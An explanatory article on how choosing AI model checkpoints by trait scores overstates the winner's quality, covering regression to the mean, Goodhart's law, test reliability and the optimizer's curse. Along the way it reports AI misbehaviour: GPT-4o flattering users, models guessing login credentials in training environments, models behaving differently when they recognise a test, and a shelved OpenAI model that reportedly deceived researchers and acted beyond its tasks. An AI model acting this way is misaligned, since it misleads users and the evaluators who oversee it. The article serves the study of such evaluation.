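# How choosing AI models by their personality and trait scores selects for measurement error

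## How developers use trait scores to choose a model

The companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it flatters people, whether it admits ignorance, how warm it sounds and how readily it goes along with harmful requests. They use the results to decide which version to release. The winning version's score is usually somewhat better than its behavior in real use, because choosing high scores favors versions that scored well partly through test error. This happens even if the developer never used the test in training. The size of the overstatement, and how much of it a developer can remove, depend on the test, the number of versions compared and the kind of errors the test makes.

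Developers have many versions of a model to compare because of how they train it. They first teach a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then turn it into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and each update makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A run takes many steps, and along the way developers save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Developers also make variants, which are models that start from the same base but differ in recipe, data mix, prompt or random seed (the number that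 fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples). A candidate is any checkpoint or variant that a developer is comparing for release or further training.

A trait score is the number that a questionnaire, a behavioral test or a judge model assigns to a candidate model for one trait. A questionnaire presents the model with statements, as a personality inventory does with a person. A behavioral test places the model in a situation, such as a conversation with a user who insists on a wrong answer, and counts how often the model gives in. A judge model is a second language model that reads a conversation and grades it. Developers use the score as a proxy for the candidate's true trait level, which is how strongly the candidate would show the trait in the real use that the score should predict. Nobody can observe the true level before release, so a few thousand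 test conversations have to represent the many that follow. The score will differ from the true level by some amount, partly by chance and partly because of errors that repeating the test would not fix.

### Decisions that rest on scores

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints from the last part of a training run and a score for each on sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interests. The developer could release the checkpoint with the best score, or set a pass mark in advance and let through any checkpoint that meets it. Either rule is a gate, meaning that it lets a candidate proceed only if its scores are good enough or the best in the pool.

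Developers also use trait scores to decide how to set up the next training run. If variants trained with a new data mix score lower on flattery than variants trained without it, the developer keeps the new mix. Choosing a data mix this way is also selection on imperfect scores, though less obviously so, and a developer may do it many times before one release.

Companies combine these rules with much judgment and publish little about how they do it. Public examples include a gate that failed, a gate that worked and a recipe that changed after testing. There is less public evidence of companies choosing the top scorer, and none of the cases below is a documented instance of a laboratory releasing whichever checkpoint scored highest.

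### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. According to OpenAI, staff often tested many minor changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model, and then evaluated that model for launch.

OpenAI staff ran the candidate model on a broad range of datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treated the offline results as a proxy for how useful it would be. Experienced model designers also spent time talking with it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release.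 Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The April 2025 candidate combined changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. The candidate's offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable evaluation and A/B results more weight than these concerns, which had no measurements behind them, and released the model.

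The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users got a model that flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

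In its May 2 post, the company said the launch was "the wrong call". It committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an early phase for some releases in which volunteers could try the model and give feedback.

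The episode is weaker evidence about selection than it looks. The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training was therefore probably pushing the model towards agreeable answers before anybody compared candidates. OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy, so there was no sycophancy score that could have come out too high. Selection may also have contributed, because a team that keeps adjustments that test well will keep some that were merely lucky. But OpenAI's account gives no scores for the separate adjustments, and its early assessment was that they may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

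### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

OpenAI lacked a test for the one trait that turned out to matter. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tries to cover as many traits as it can with one large procedure, its automated behavioral audit. A description appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a system card being the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. (Fable and Mythos have identical weights. Fable carries extra safeguards for general use.)

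For each model tested, an investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions, each simulating a scenario. The scenarios come from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 descriptions, or roughly two sessions per description. Some are attempts at misuse, and some give the model an opportunity to misbehave, with high or low stakes. Others imitate routine work with simulated users or explore odd situations that might draw out surprising behavior. A separate judge model then reads the transcripts and scores every transcript on the same several dozen dimensions, including character traits, whatever the conversation was about.

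The resulting scores can be quite specific. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, describes one of the scales from the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The scale covers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge grades it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the awareness influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. This matters here mainly because acting differently during tests can distort a model's other scores.

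Anthropic saves "snapshots", its word for checkpoints, at various points in training. It also keeps different versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" one without safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card come from the final snapshots. But Anthropic also tested continuously during post-training and reports results from some earlier snapshots, so it had behavioral results while it could still change the model or its successors.

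One such result did change a recipe. Early in the run, reviewers noticed that some computer-use environments, training tasks in which the model operates a graphical desktop, were rewarding it for guessing login credentials. The company built a separate test using desktops without this fault and found that every production Claude model guessed at credentials in 100% of attempts. It then reviewed all the computer-use environments, concluded that about half encouraged or allowed hacks, and removed those from future runs until it could improve them. It also added measures to the audit for motivated reasoning and for sandbox escape, in which a model gets out of its closed test environment.

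None of this is evidence that Anthropic releases whichever snapshot does best on the audit. It doesn't require a new model to set a record, since it released Mythos 5.1 even though that model did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior, meaning behavior at odds with what a model's developers intend. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best scores of any model to date on the audit, but the record doesn't show how the company chose that checkpoint. Even if the scores played no part in that choice, a reader who singles out the record holder is selecting the maximum of a long series of results.

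Anthropic also tries to keep its alignment evaluations separate from training. Except where the card notes otherwise, the two do not share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs. This makes it harder for a model to learn the test, but it does not protect against selection, which requires no learning. Running many snapshots through one audit may still weaken the audit as evidence.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

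On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human assistance. In internal testing, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

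In early 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. By these accounts, deception in testing now counted towards stopping a launch, at some commercial cost. It is less clear how well the tests separate good candidates from bad. For any candidate near the pass mark, that depends on how much its scores would change if the company ran the tests again.

### Goodhart's law

In all these cases, a company wants good behavior in use but acts on a score. Goodhart's law describes the general risk. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is a later, looser wording of what the economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

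Taken that way the law is too vague to calculate with. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four ways in which it can come true:

- Regressional Goodhart: the selected candidate's proxy score overstates its true value because selection also favors lucky error.
- Extremal Goodhart: the link between proxy and true value that holds for ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme scorers.
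- Causal Goodhart: the proxy and the true value go together without the proxy causing the true value, so someone who pushes up the proxy may leave the true value where it was.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with aims of its own learns which proxy is in use and games it.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the proxy. Training GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings comes close to an example, since good answers normally get approval but a model can also get it through flattery. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that responds to the measure. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only a pool of candidates and a ranking.

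Suppose a developer has twenty finished checkpoints that would all flatter users equally often, and runs each through a sycophancy test once. Their scores will still differ because each checkpoint's answers vary from one sample to the next, and the best score will almost certainly be better than that checkpoint's true level. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and here it results from selection alone, without any further training.

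A second pool of twenty might include a checkpoint that contradicts every user, whether the user is right or wrong. On a test that counts how often a model gives in to mistaken users, this checkpoint will look the least sycophantic. Among the other nineteen, those that give in less often also tend to answer more accurately, so a developer who had studied only those would have good reason to trust the test. But the top score comes from contrariness rather than accuracy. This is the extremal form, and again no training step used the test. If the developer repeated the test with fresh samples, the lucky checkpoint in the first pool would probably fall back among the others, while the contrary one in the second would probably win again.

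## What makes a trait score wrong

To see why a second test would expose the lucky checkpoint but not the contrary one, it helps to write a trait score as a sum of four parts:

score = true trait level + shared error + persistent error + random error

Shared error is the same for every candidate. For example, a judge model that grades all answers five points too generously raises every score by five points. Persistent error is specific to one candidate and shifts its score in the same direction each time it takes this kind of test. Random error changes when the developer repeats the test with new items (the test's questions or scenarios) or new samples of the candidate's answers.

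Suppose checkpoints A and B take an honesty test scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and suppose that somebody could see all the parts:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trait level | 70 | 73 | −3 |
| Shared error | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Persistent error | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| Random error | +3 | −2 | +5 |
| Score | 82 | 75 | +7 |

Checkpoint A scores 7 points higher than checkpoint B, although B is more honest by 3 points. The error they share, which raises both scores by 5 points, doesn't contribute to this gap because it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. It would matter if the developer compared each score with a fixed pass mark, because both checkpoints look 5 points better than they are.

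Random error contributes 5 points to A's lead, and more testing would shrink that contribution. Statisticians usually express the size of random error as a standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. When a score averages n independent items, the SD of its random error is the SD for one item divided by √n, so using four times as many items halves it. With a very long test, A would still lead, 79 to 77, because repeating the same test doesn't reduce persistent error, and the developer would make the wrong choice with more confidence.

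Which errors persist depends partly on what the developer changes between runs. An unlucky choice of questions is random error if each run draws new questions, but in practice it acts like persistent error if every run uses the same list. The same is true of the questions' wording and the choice of judge.

### Where the errors come from

A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. This sampling noise is random error, and it can be small even when a test is badly wrong, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that a score is accurate. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients from published cases and filled in a standard questionnaire on eating disorders. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 independent runs gave the same score. Yet the models'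 scores were higher than those published for the real patients.

The choice of test material also adds random error. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports how often a model gave in to a jury of other models that backed a wrong answer, over 400 multiple-choice questions. Repeating the test on the same model, with the jury's wrong answers redrawn at random, changed the rate from 75.75% to 78.00% and then 79.50%. This variation was too small to undermine the study's main comparisons, which involved gaps of about 15 points or more. But two checkpoints from one training run might well differ by less than this variation of about 4 points.

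Wording and answer order can move scores much further. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that one model's personality scores differed significantly across three prompts with the same meaning. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. When every candidate gets the same wording, any effect that moves all their scores equally is shared error, which cancels when the scores are compared. Any additional effect on a particular candidate is persistent error as long as the developer keeps that wording.

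Biases in the judge models also distort scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyzed 350,000 judgments of general answer quality, in which nine judge models scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts). A judge distorts comparisons if it scores some systems lower than other judges do and some higher, but not if it scores every system equally low. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this error. Averaging over more judges does, because their biases partly cancel, but any bias that all the judges share remains. On the public question sets, answer length accounted for 13–17% of the variance between systems, so a long-winded candidate could keep an undeserved advantage under any panel of this sort.

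In many behavioral tests the model has to talk to a user, and a second language model usually plays that user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate on a set of retail tasks differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two Claude models played the user. Different simulated users probably share some of this error. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes them as too accommodating, so that they count a conversation as a success where a real person would have walked away. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which put 451 people in the simulated user's place, also found that GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than people did, by 18% of the scale.

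A simulated user that is equally generous to every candidate doesn't change their ranking, but one that favors some candidates can. In an experiment in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered the simulated user's feedback to favor one selected agent. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the three existing sets of checks on simulator quality detected the favoritism. The experiment did not measure how often such favoritism occurs without deliberate alteration.

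Questionnaires bring two further problems, both familiar from research on people. The first is answering by habit, whatever the statement. People tend to agree, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether five language models do too, by turning neutral two-option questions into yes/no questions about the same legal texts. In English, the models leaned towards "no" instead. The number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% for one model and by 203% for another. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, even though "no" then meant agreeing. Because the habit is much stronger in some models than in others, most of it won't cancel out when their scores are compared.

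A questionnaire can expose a model's habit of agreeing by including reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait ("I am introverted" on a scale for extraversion). If the habit raises the score by some amount b on ordinary items and lowers it by b on reversed ones, the scores from the two halves of the test differ by 2b and their average is correct. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored the two halves separately for 56 models and found that they gave different profiles. It concluded that response bias, rather than any underlying trait, governs the apparent consistency of the models' answers. Balancing the two kinds of item removes this bias only to the extent that the habit is equally strong on both.

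The second problem is that models can give the socially desirable answer instead of the accurate one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities and fill in a questionnaire on five broad traits, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between two statements of nearly equal desirability, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, although most scores then matched the intended personalities somewhat less well.

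When models were explicitly told to fake, their answers shifted by different amounts, so faking can add a persistent error to comparisons between them. The experiment measures how far answers can move rather than how far they normally do. But post-training rewards agreeable answers, and it may have affected two variants to different degrees. Behavioral tests can also give wrong scores if a model recognizes the test and behaves better during it.

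### Psychological tests on language models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked for several of these errors in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and ran each model five times with different random seeds. They then changed one feature of the test at a time and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. Most models answered rephrased items about as consistently as 150 human participants did. Most also kept at least 75% of their answers when the final colon of the prompt was changed to a question mark. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

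Jung and colleagues also compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The scores correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts (0.47 between sexism and racism), but they did not predict the models' behavior. For sexism and racism, the correlation with behavior was negative, so a developer who picked the model with the lowest sexism score would have tended to get one that wrote more stereotyped letters.

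Jung and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that blunt statements about women trigger a model's guardrails, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would be a persistent error, and it would be larger in models with stronger guardrails. It could also explain why the questionnaires agree with each other, since a model that rejects one offensive statement will probably reject others. The evidence is limited because the study used only one task for each trait or moral value, scored the letters with a word list, and compared models from different families rather than from one training run. Still, the negative correlations are a serious warning against choosing a model by questionnaire.

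*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result using an adapted version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test of 567 true-or-false statements. Few of the statements reveal what they measure, and the test has built-in scales for careless or mechanical answering. One of these, TRIN, detects respondents who answer "true" to everything. It flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time, and the researchers excluded that model. Another, VRIN, rises when answers contradict each other. Models scoring above 80, the traditional limit for people, gave untrustworthy results, and those scoring 60 or more showed signs of problems.

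For most of the models that remained, answers to the items on each scale were about as consistent with one another as people's answers are. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was around 0.8. When a prompt told a large instruction-tuned model to act, for example, strongly depressed, its score on the matching scale moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time. Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is a valid test for language models, but they showed only that models can answer in character and that the consistency scales can identify some that answer mechanically. They did not test whether a model's score predicts its behavior with users, and the other questionnaires failed that test.

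A test used to compare candidates must also work the same way for each of them. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance, and it fails when persistent error varies between candidates. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that researchers may need to establish invariance before they interpret a difference in scores between two model versions as a difference in the trait.

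### Reliability and the pool of candidates

Reliability, written r, is the share of the variance in scores, among the candidates compared, that comes from real differences in the trait. Variance is the square of the SD, and the variances of independent parts add up. If random error is the only error that differs between candidates, then

r = (SD of true levels)² / [(SD of true levels)² + (SD of random error)²]

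A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores reflects true differences and 30% is error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a common convention of treating reliability above 0.7 as acceptable.

A test's reliability depends on how much the candidates' true levels vary as well as on the test's noise, so the same test can be reliable for one pool and unreliable for another. For example, a test might have a random error with an SD of 3 points. A research group tries it on models from many companies, whose true levels have an SD of 10, and finds a reliability of 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. A developer reads this figure and uses the test on sibling checkpoints from one run, whose true levels have an SD of only 2. For these checkpoints, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31.

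If true levels and errors are normally distributed, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen models is truly better about 91% of the time in the first pool and about 69% of the time in the second. The developer would need 25 times as many items to bring reliability back to 0.92 with the siblings.

Anand's data show the same effect in real scores. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance of individual judgments across all 42 systems and 2.8% among ten current frontier models. On questions Anand had picked because they separate systems well, the share fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. A single judge had a 45–49% chance of putting neighbors in the true top ten in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A third set, Arena-Hard, still separated the frontier models fairly well (15.7%), so a good choice of questions can help.

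Anand also calculates how much asking more questions can raise reliability when there is only one judge. Let V be the variance of true differences between systems, and let J be the variance of the judge's particular preferences among them. As the number of questions grows, the other errors average out and reliability approaches a ceiling of V / (V + J). With current judge models, this ceiling was 0.80 on MT-Bench and 0.92 on Arena-Hard. It rose to 0.99 when the judges compared two answers side by side instead of grading each alone, but that method was biased by order, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

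Many published reliability figures come from one model rather than a pool of models. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that researchers often treat a single model as a population and count its responses to many prompts as the individuals. The alphas in the MMPI study, for example, measure how well the items agree across the characters that one model plays. Those characters can range from cheerful to deeply depressed, and such a wide range makes a high alpha easy to get. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar problem. When one judge with one prompt scores a bank of responses, the usual coefficient may reflect the bank of responses, even though it appears to describe the judge.

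Repeating a test cannot distinguish persistent error from the trait. If the sibling checkpoints have persistent errors with an SD of 2, as large as their true differences, the variances are 4 for true differences, 4 for persistent error and 9 for random error. If the developer runs the test twice, the two sets of scores will correlate at (4 + 4) / 17, or 0.47, and the developer may take that as the reliability. But true differences account for only 4 / 17 of the variance, or 0.24. Response habits can similarly inflate alpha, since a model that gives the desirable answer to every item will look consistent.

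### Do sibling checkpoints really differ?

The SD of 2 in this example is an assumption, and there is little published evidence to replace it. The nearest study concerns cognitive biases rather than traits such as honesty. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They scored each fine-tuned model on 32 biases, on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed with the seed (SD of 0.01 or less). Most bias scores changed only moderately, but a few changed a lot. The score for favoring the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three versions of OLMo that differed only in their seed. In three versions of T5, the score for favoring one's own group was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

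Each of these scores averages about 1,000 test cases, so chance in individual answers can hardly explain jumps that large. The seeds may have produced models that really behave differently, or one model may have picked up a response habit, such as preferring one end of the answer scale, that the test counts as a bias. Itzhak and colleagues did not try to distinguish these explanations. Their results suggest that a developer shouldn't assume models trained with different seeds have similar traits because they are equally knowledgeable, and that the differences may be large for one trait and negligible for another.

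Other studies compare stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the released stages of open models, from the base model to the version trained on human preferences, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares self-reported traits before and after alignment training. Scores probably differ much more between stages than between the last ten checkpoints of one run. No published study appears to report enough repeated trait tests of sibling checkpoints to separate true differences from error, so developers have to measure how reliable the scores are in their own pool.

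### How reliability limits validity

A trait test is valid to the extent that its scores reflect behavior in real use. Its reliability, r, limits its validity. If all the error is random, the score's correlation with the true level is √r, and nothing else independent of that error can correlate with the score more strongly. A reliability of 0.40 therefore limits the correlation to about 0.63. The limit is 0.55 for the sibling checkpoints, where r = 0.31, and 0.96 for the varied pool.

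A reliable test can still be inaccurate, because it can consistently give the same wrong answer. Anand compared judge models with human experts on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The larger panel was no better than the single judge at identifying the experts' top three systems, and did so little more often than chance.

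## Why the highest score overstates the model that earned it

A test's reliability determines how much of a winner's lead comes from luck, on average. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints near the end of a training run and gives each the same honesty test, scored from 0 to 100. The average score is 70. As in the earlier example of sibling checkpoints, the true levels have an SD of 2 points and the random error has an SD of 3. Both are normally distributed, the error is unrelated to how honest a checkpoint is, and for now there is no persistent error.

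One checkpoint scores 76.5, which is 6.5 points above the average. This lead is more likely to combine some extra honesty with a good deal of luck than to come entirely from either one. Only about one checkpoint in 1,700 is really at least 6.5 points more honest than average, which is 3.25 SDs above the mean, and an average checkpoint gets that much luck in about one test in 66. The likeliest split divides the lead in proportion to the two variances, which are 4 for the true levels and 9 for the error, so 2 points are real and 4.5 are luck. With normal distributions, this is also the average split among checkpoints with that score.

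The real part is 4/13 of the lead, and 4/13 is the reliability, r, of the test for this pool (0.31). In general,

expected true lead = r × measured lead

The same rule applies below the average, so a checkpoint that scores 63.5 probably has a true level of about 68. If the developer tested both checkpoints again with fresh questions, their scores would be 72 and 68 on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, while the checkpoints stay the same.

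### How far ahead the best of a pool looks

The size of the winner's lead depends on how widely the scores vary and on N, the number of candidates. Let k(N) be the expected value of the highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in SDs above the mean. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula for a draw of any rank. For the highest draw it reduces to

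k(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Raising Φ(x) to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the other draws fall below x. We multiply by N because any of the candidates could be the winner. For most values of N, a computer has to evaluate the integral numerically.

The best of N candidates then has, on average:

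- a measured lead of k(N) × SD of scores
- a true lead of r × k(N) × SD of scores
- an overstatement of (1 − r) × k(N) × SD of scores

This overstatement is the winner's curse. In the example, the SD of scores is √(4 + 9), or 3.61 points, which gives these averages:

| Checkpoints compared | k(N) | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
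| 10 | 1.54 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

The highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints scores 76.7 on average, but its true level averages 72.1. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

Comparing more checkpoints increases the overstatement, but by less with each one added. In this model, the winner's true lead grows in the same proportion, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an honest checkpoint as well as a lucky one. Error therefore makes up the same share of the lead in every row, 69%, which is 1 − r.

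The number of candidates doesn't change the estimate of the winner's true score once the winner's measured score, the pool's average and r are known. A checkpoint with a measured lead of 6.7 points over the average has an expected true lead of 2.1, whether it beat 19 others or 99. The number of candidates matters when someone knows only that a model came top, or has to predict the overstatement before running the tests.

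All these figures are averages. Among checkpoints with a measured lead of 6.7 points, the true lead averages 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Such a checkpoint therefore has about an 11% chance of being no more honest than the average of its pool, and almost no chance of having a true lead as large as its measured one.

### What a longer test changes

If the developer uses four times as many questions, the SD of the random error falls from 3 points to 1.5 and reliability rises from 0.31 to 0.64. The highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints now has a measured lead of 4.7 points, of which 3.0 are real and 1.7 are overstatement. Its measured lead is smaller than the winner's was with fewer questions, but on average it is more honest.

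Testing 100 checkpoints on the original test instead of 20 takes five times as much testing and gives a true lead of 2.8 and an overstatement of 6.3. The longer test leads to a slightly better choice and a much more accurate score, with less testing. This wouldn't hold for a test that was already very reliable, because it would have little error left to remove.

The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error in the pool, which averages k(N) times the SD of the error, or 5.6 points for 20 checkpoints on the shorter test. The winner's curse reaches this limit when all the candidates are equally good, because the one with the largest error then wins. Real differences reduce it to 4.7 points in the example, since a checkpoint can also win by being more honest. If the candidates were equally good, the winner's measured lead would be smaller (5.6 points instead of 6.7), but all of it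 would be error.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026), a theoretical paper on models that all answer the same questions, shows how this limit depends on the length of the test. When several models are equally good, the number of extra correct answers the top scorer gets by luck grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the first quarter of a test produces about half of the final surplus. As a share of the questions, the surplus shrinks with the square root, so a test four times as long halves the overstatement, from 5.6 points to 2.8. In the worked example, the overstatement fell faster, from 4.7 points to 1.7, because real differences between the models also determined more of the ranking on the longer test.

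### The optimizer's curse and the breeder's equation

The result is much older than language models. Harrison and March (1984) studied the gap between what a decision-maker expects from a chosen option and what it delivers, which they called postdecision surprise. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name "optimizer's curse" to their paper.

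Smith and Winkler studied decisions such as how to develop an oil field, where analysts estimate the value of each plan and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three plans are worth the same and each estimate has an error with an SD of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With ten plans, it is 1.54 too high, which is k(10) in the table.

The curse does not depend on the normal distribution. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) assumes only that scores are unbiased. Let W be the candidate with the highest score and B the candidate with the highest true level. W's score is at least as high as B's, and its true level is no higher, so W's error (score minus true level) is at least as large as B's. The test results don't affect which candidate is B, so B's error averages zero, and W's must average zero or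 more. The proof rules out an average understatement, but it doesn't give the size of the overstatement, which depends on the distributions.

Smith and Winkler also calculated the expected disappointment when the three options differ in value by equal steps. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) explains that a mistake in the simulation made their original figures too low. If each step is as large as the SD of the error, the option with the highest estimate is truly the best 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 SDs instead of the 0.22 first published. With steps twice as large, the choice is right 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21 SDs instead of 0.05. The curse fades more slowly as the gaps between options grow than the original figures suggested, and some of it remains even when the choice is usually correct.

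Plant and animal breeders use the same result to predict how much a herd or crop will improve. The breeder's equation is

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds their whole generation's average. The response to selection, R, is how far their offspring's average exceeds that same figure. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. If a farmer breeds from sheep that weigh 10 kg more than the flock's average, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs should grow up about 3 kg heavier than that average. Some of the parents were heavy because of good pasture or a healthy first year, which their lambs don't inherit.

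In the comparison of checkpoints, S corresponds to the measured lead, h² to reliability, R to the true lead, and good pasture to a lucky set of questions. Breeders also write S as the selection intensity times the trait's SD, and the intensity is k(N) when they keep only the best of N animals. Breeders can weigh the lambs to see how much of the parents' superiority was real, whereas a developer who never tests the winner again has only its first score.

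### Why 20 neighboring checkpoints are fewer than 20 candidates

The formula treats the candidates as independent draws, but checkpoints from one run are not independent, because each is trained from the one before. A model may behave almost exactly the same after a few hundred more training steps, which leaves a developer little to choose between.

In an extreme case, the 20 checkpoints are five different models, each saved four times. The true levels of the five models still have an SD of 2 points, and the 20 scores still contain 20 independent random errors with an SD of 3. The highest score will have a measured lead of about 6.5 points, nearly as much as before. The true lead of the checkpoint that earned it will be only about 1.6 points instead of 2.1, and the overstatement will rise slightly, to about 4.9. Error now makes up about three quarters of the measured lead, so its share is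 no longer 1 − r. A developer who recognized the copies could average each model's four scores before choosing. The winner would then have a true lead of 1.9 points and an overstatement of about 1.

In a real run, checkpoints become less alike gradually as the distance between them grows, instead of abruptly at the edge of a group, but the direction of the effect is the same. Saving checkpoints twice as often doubles N but hardly widens the range of true levels, while each extra test is another chance for a lucky score.

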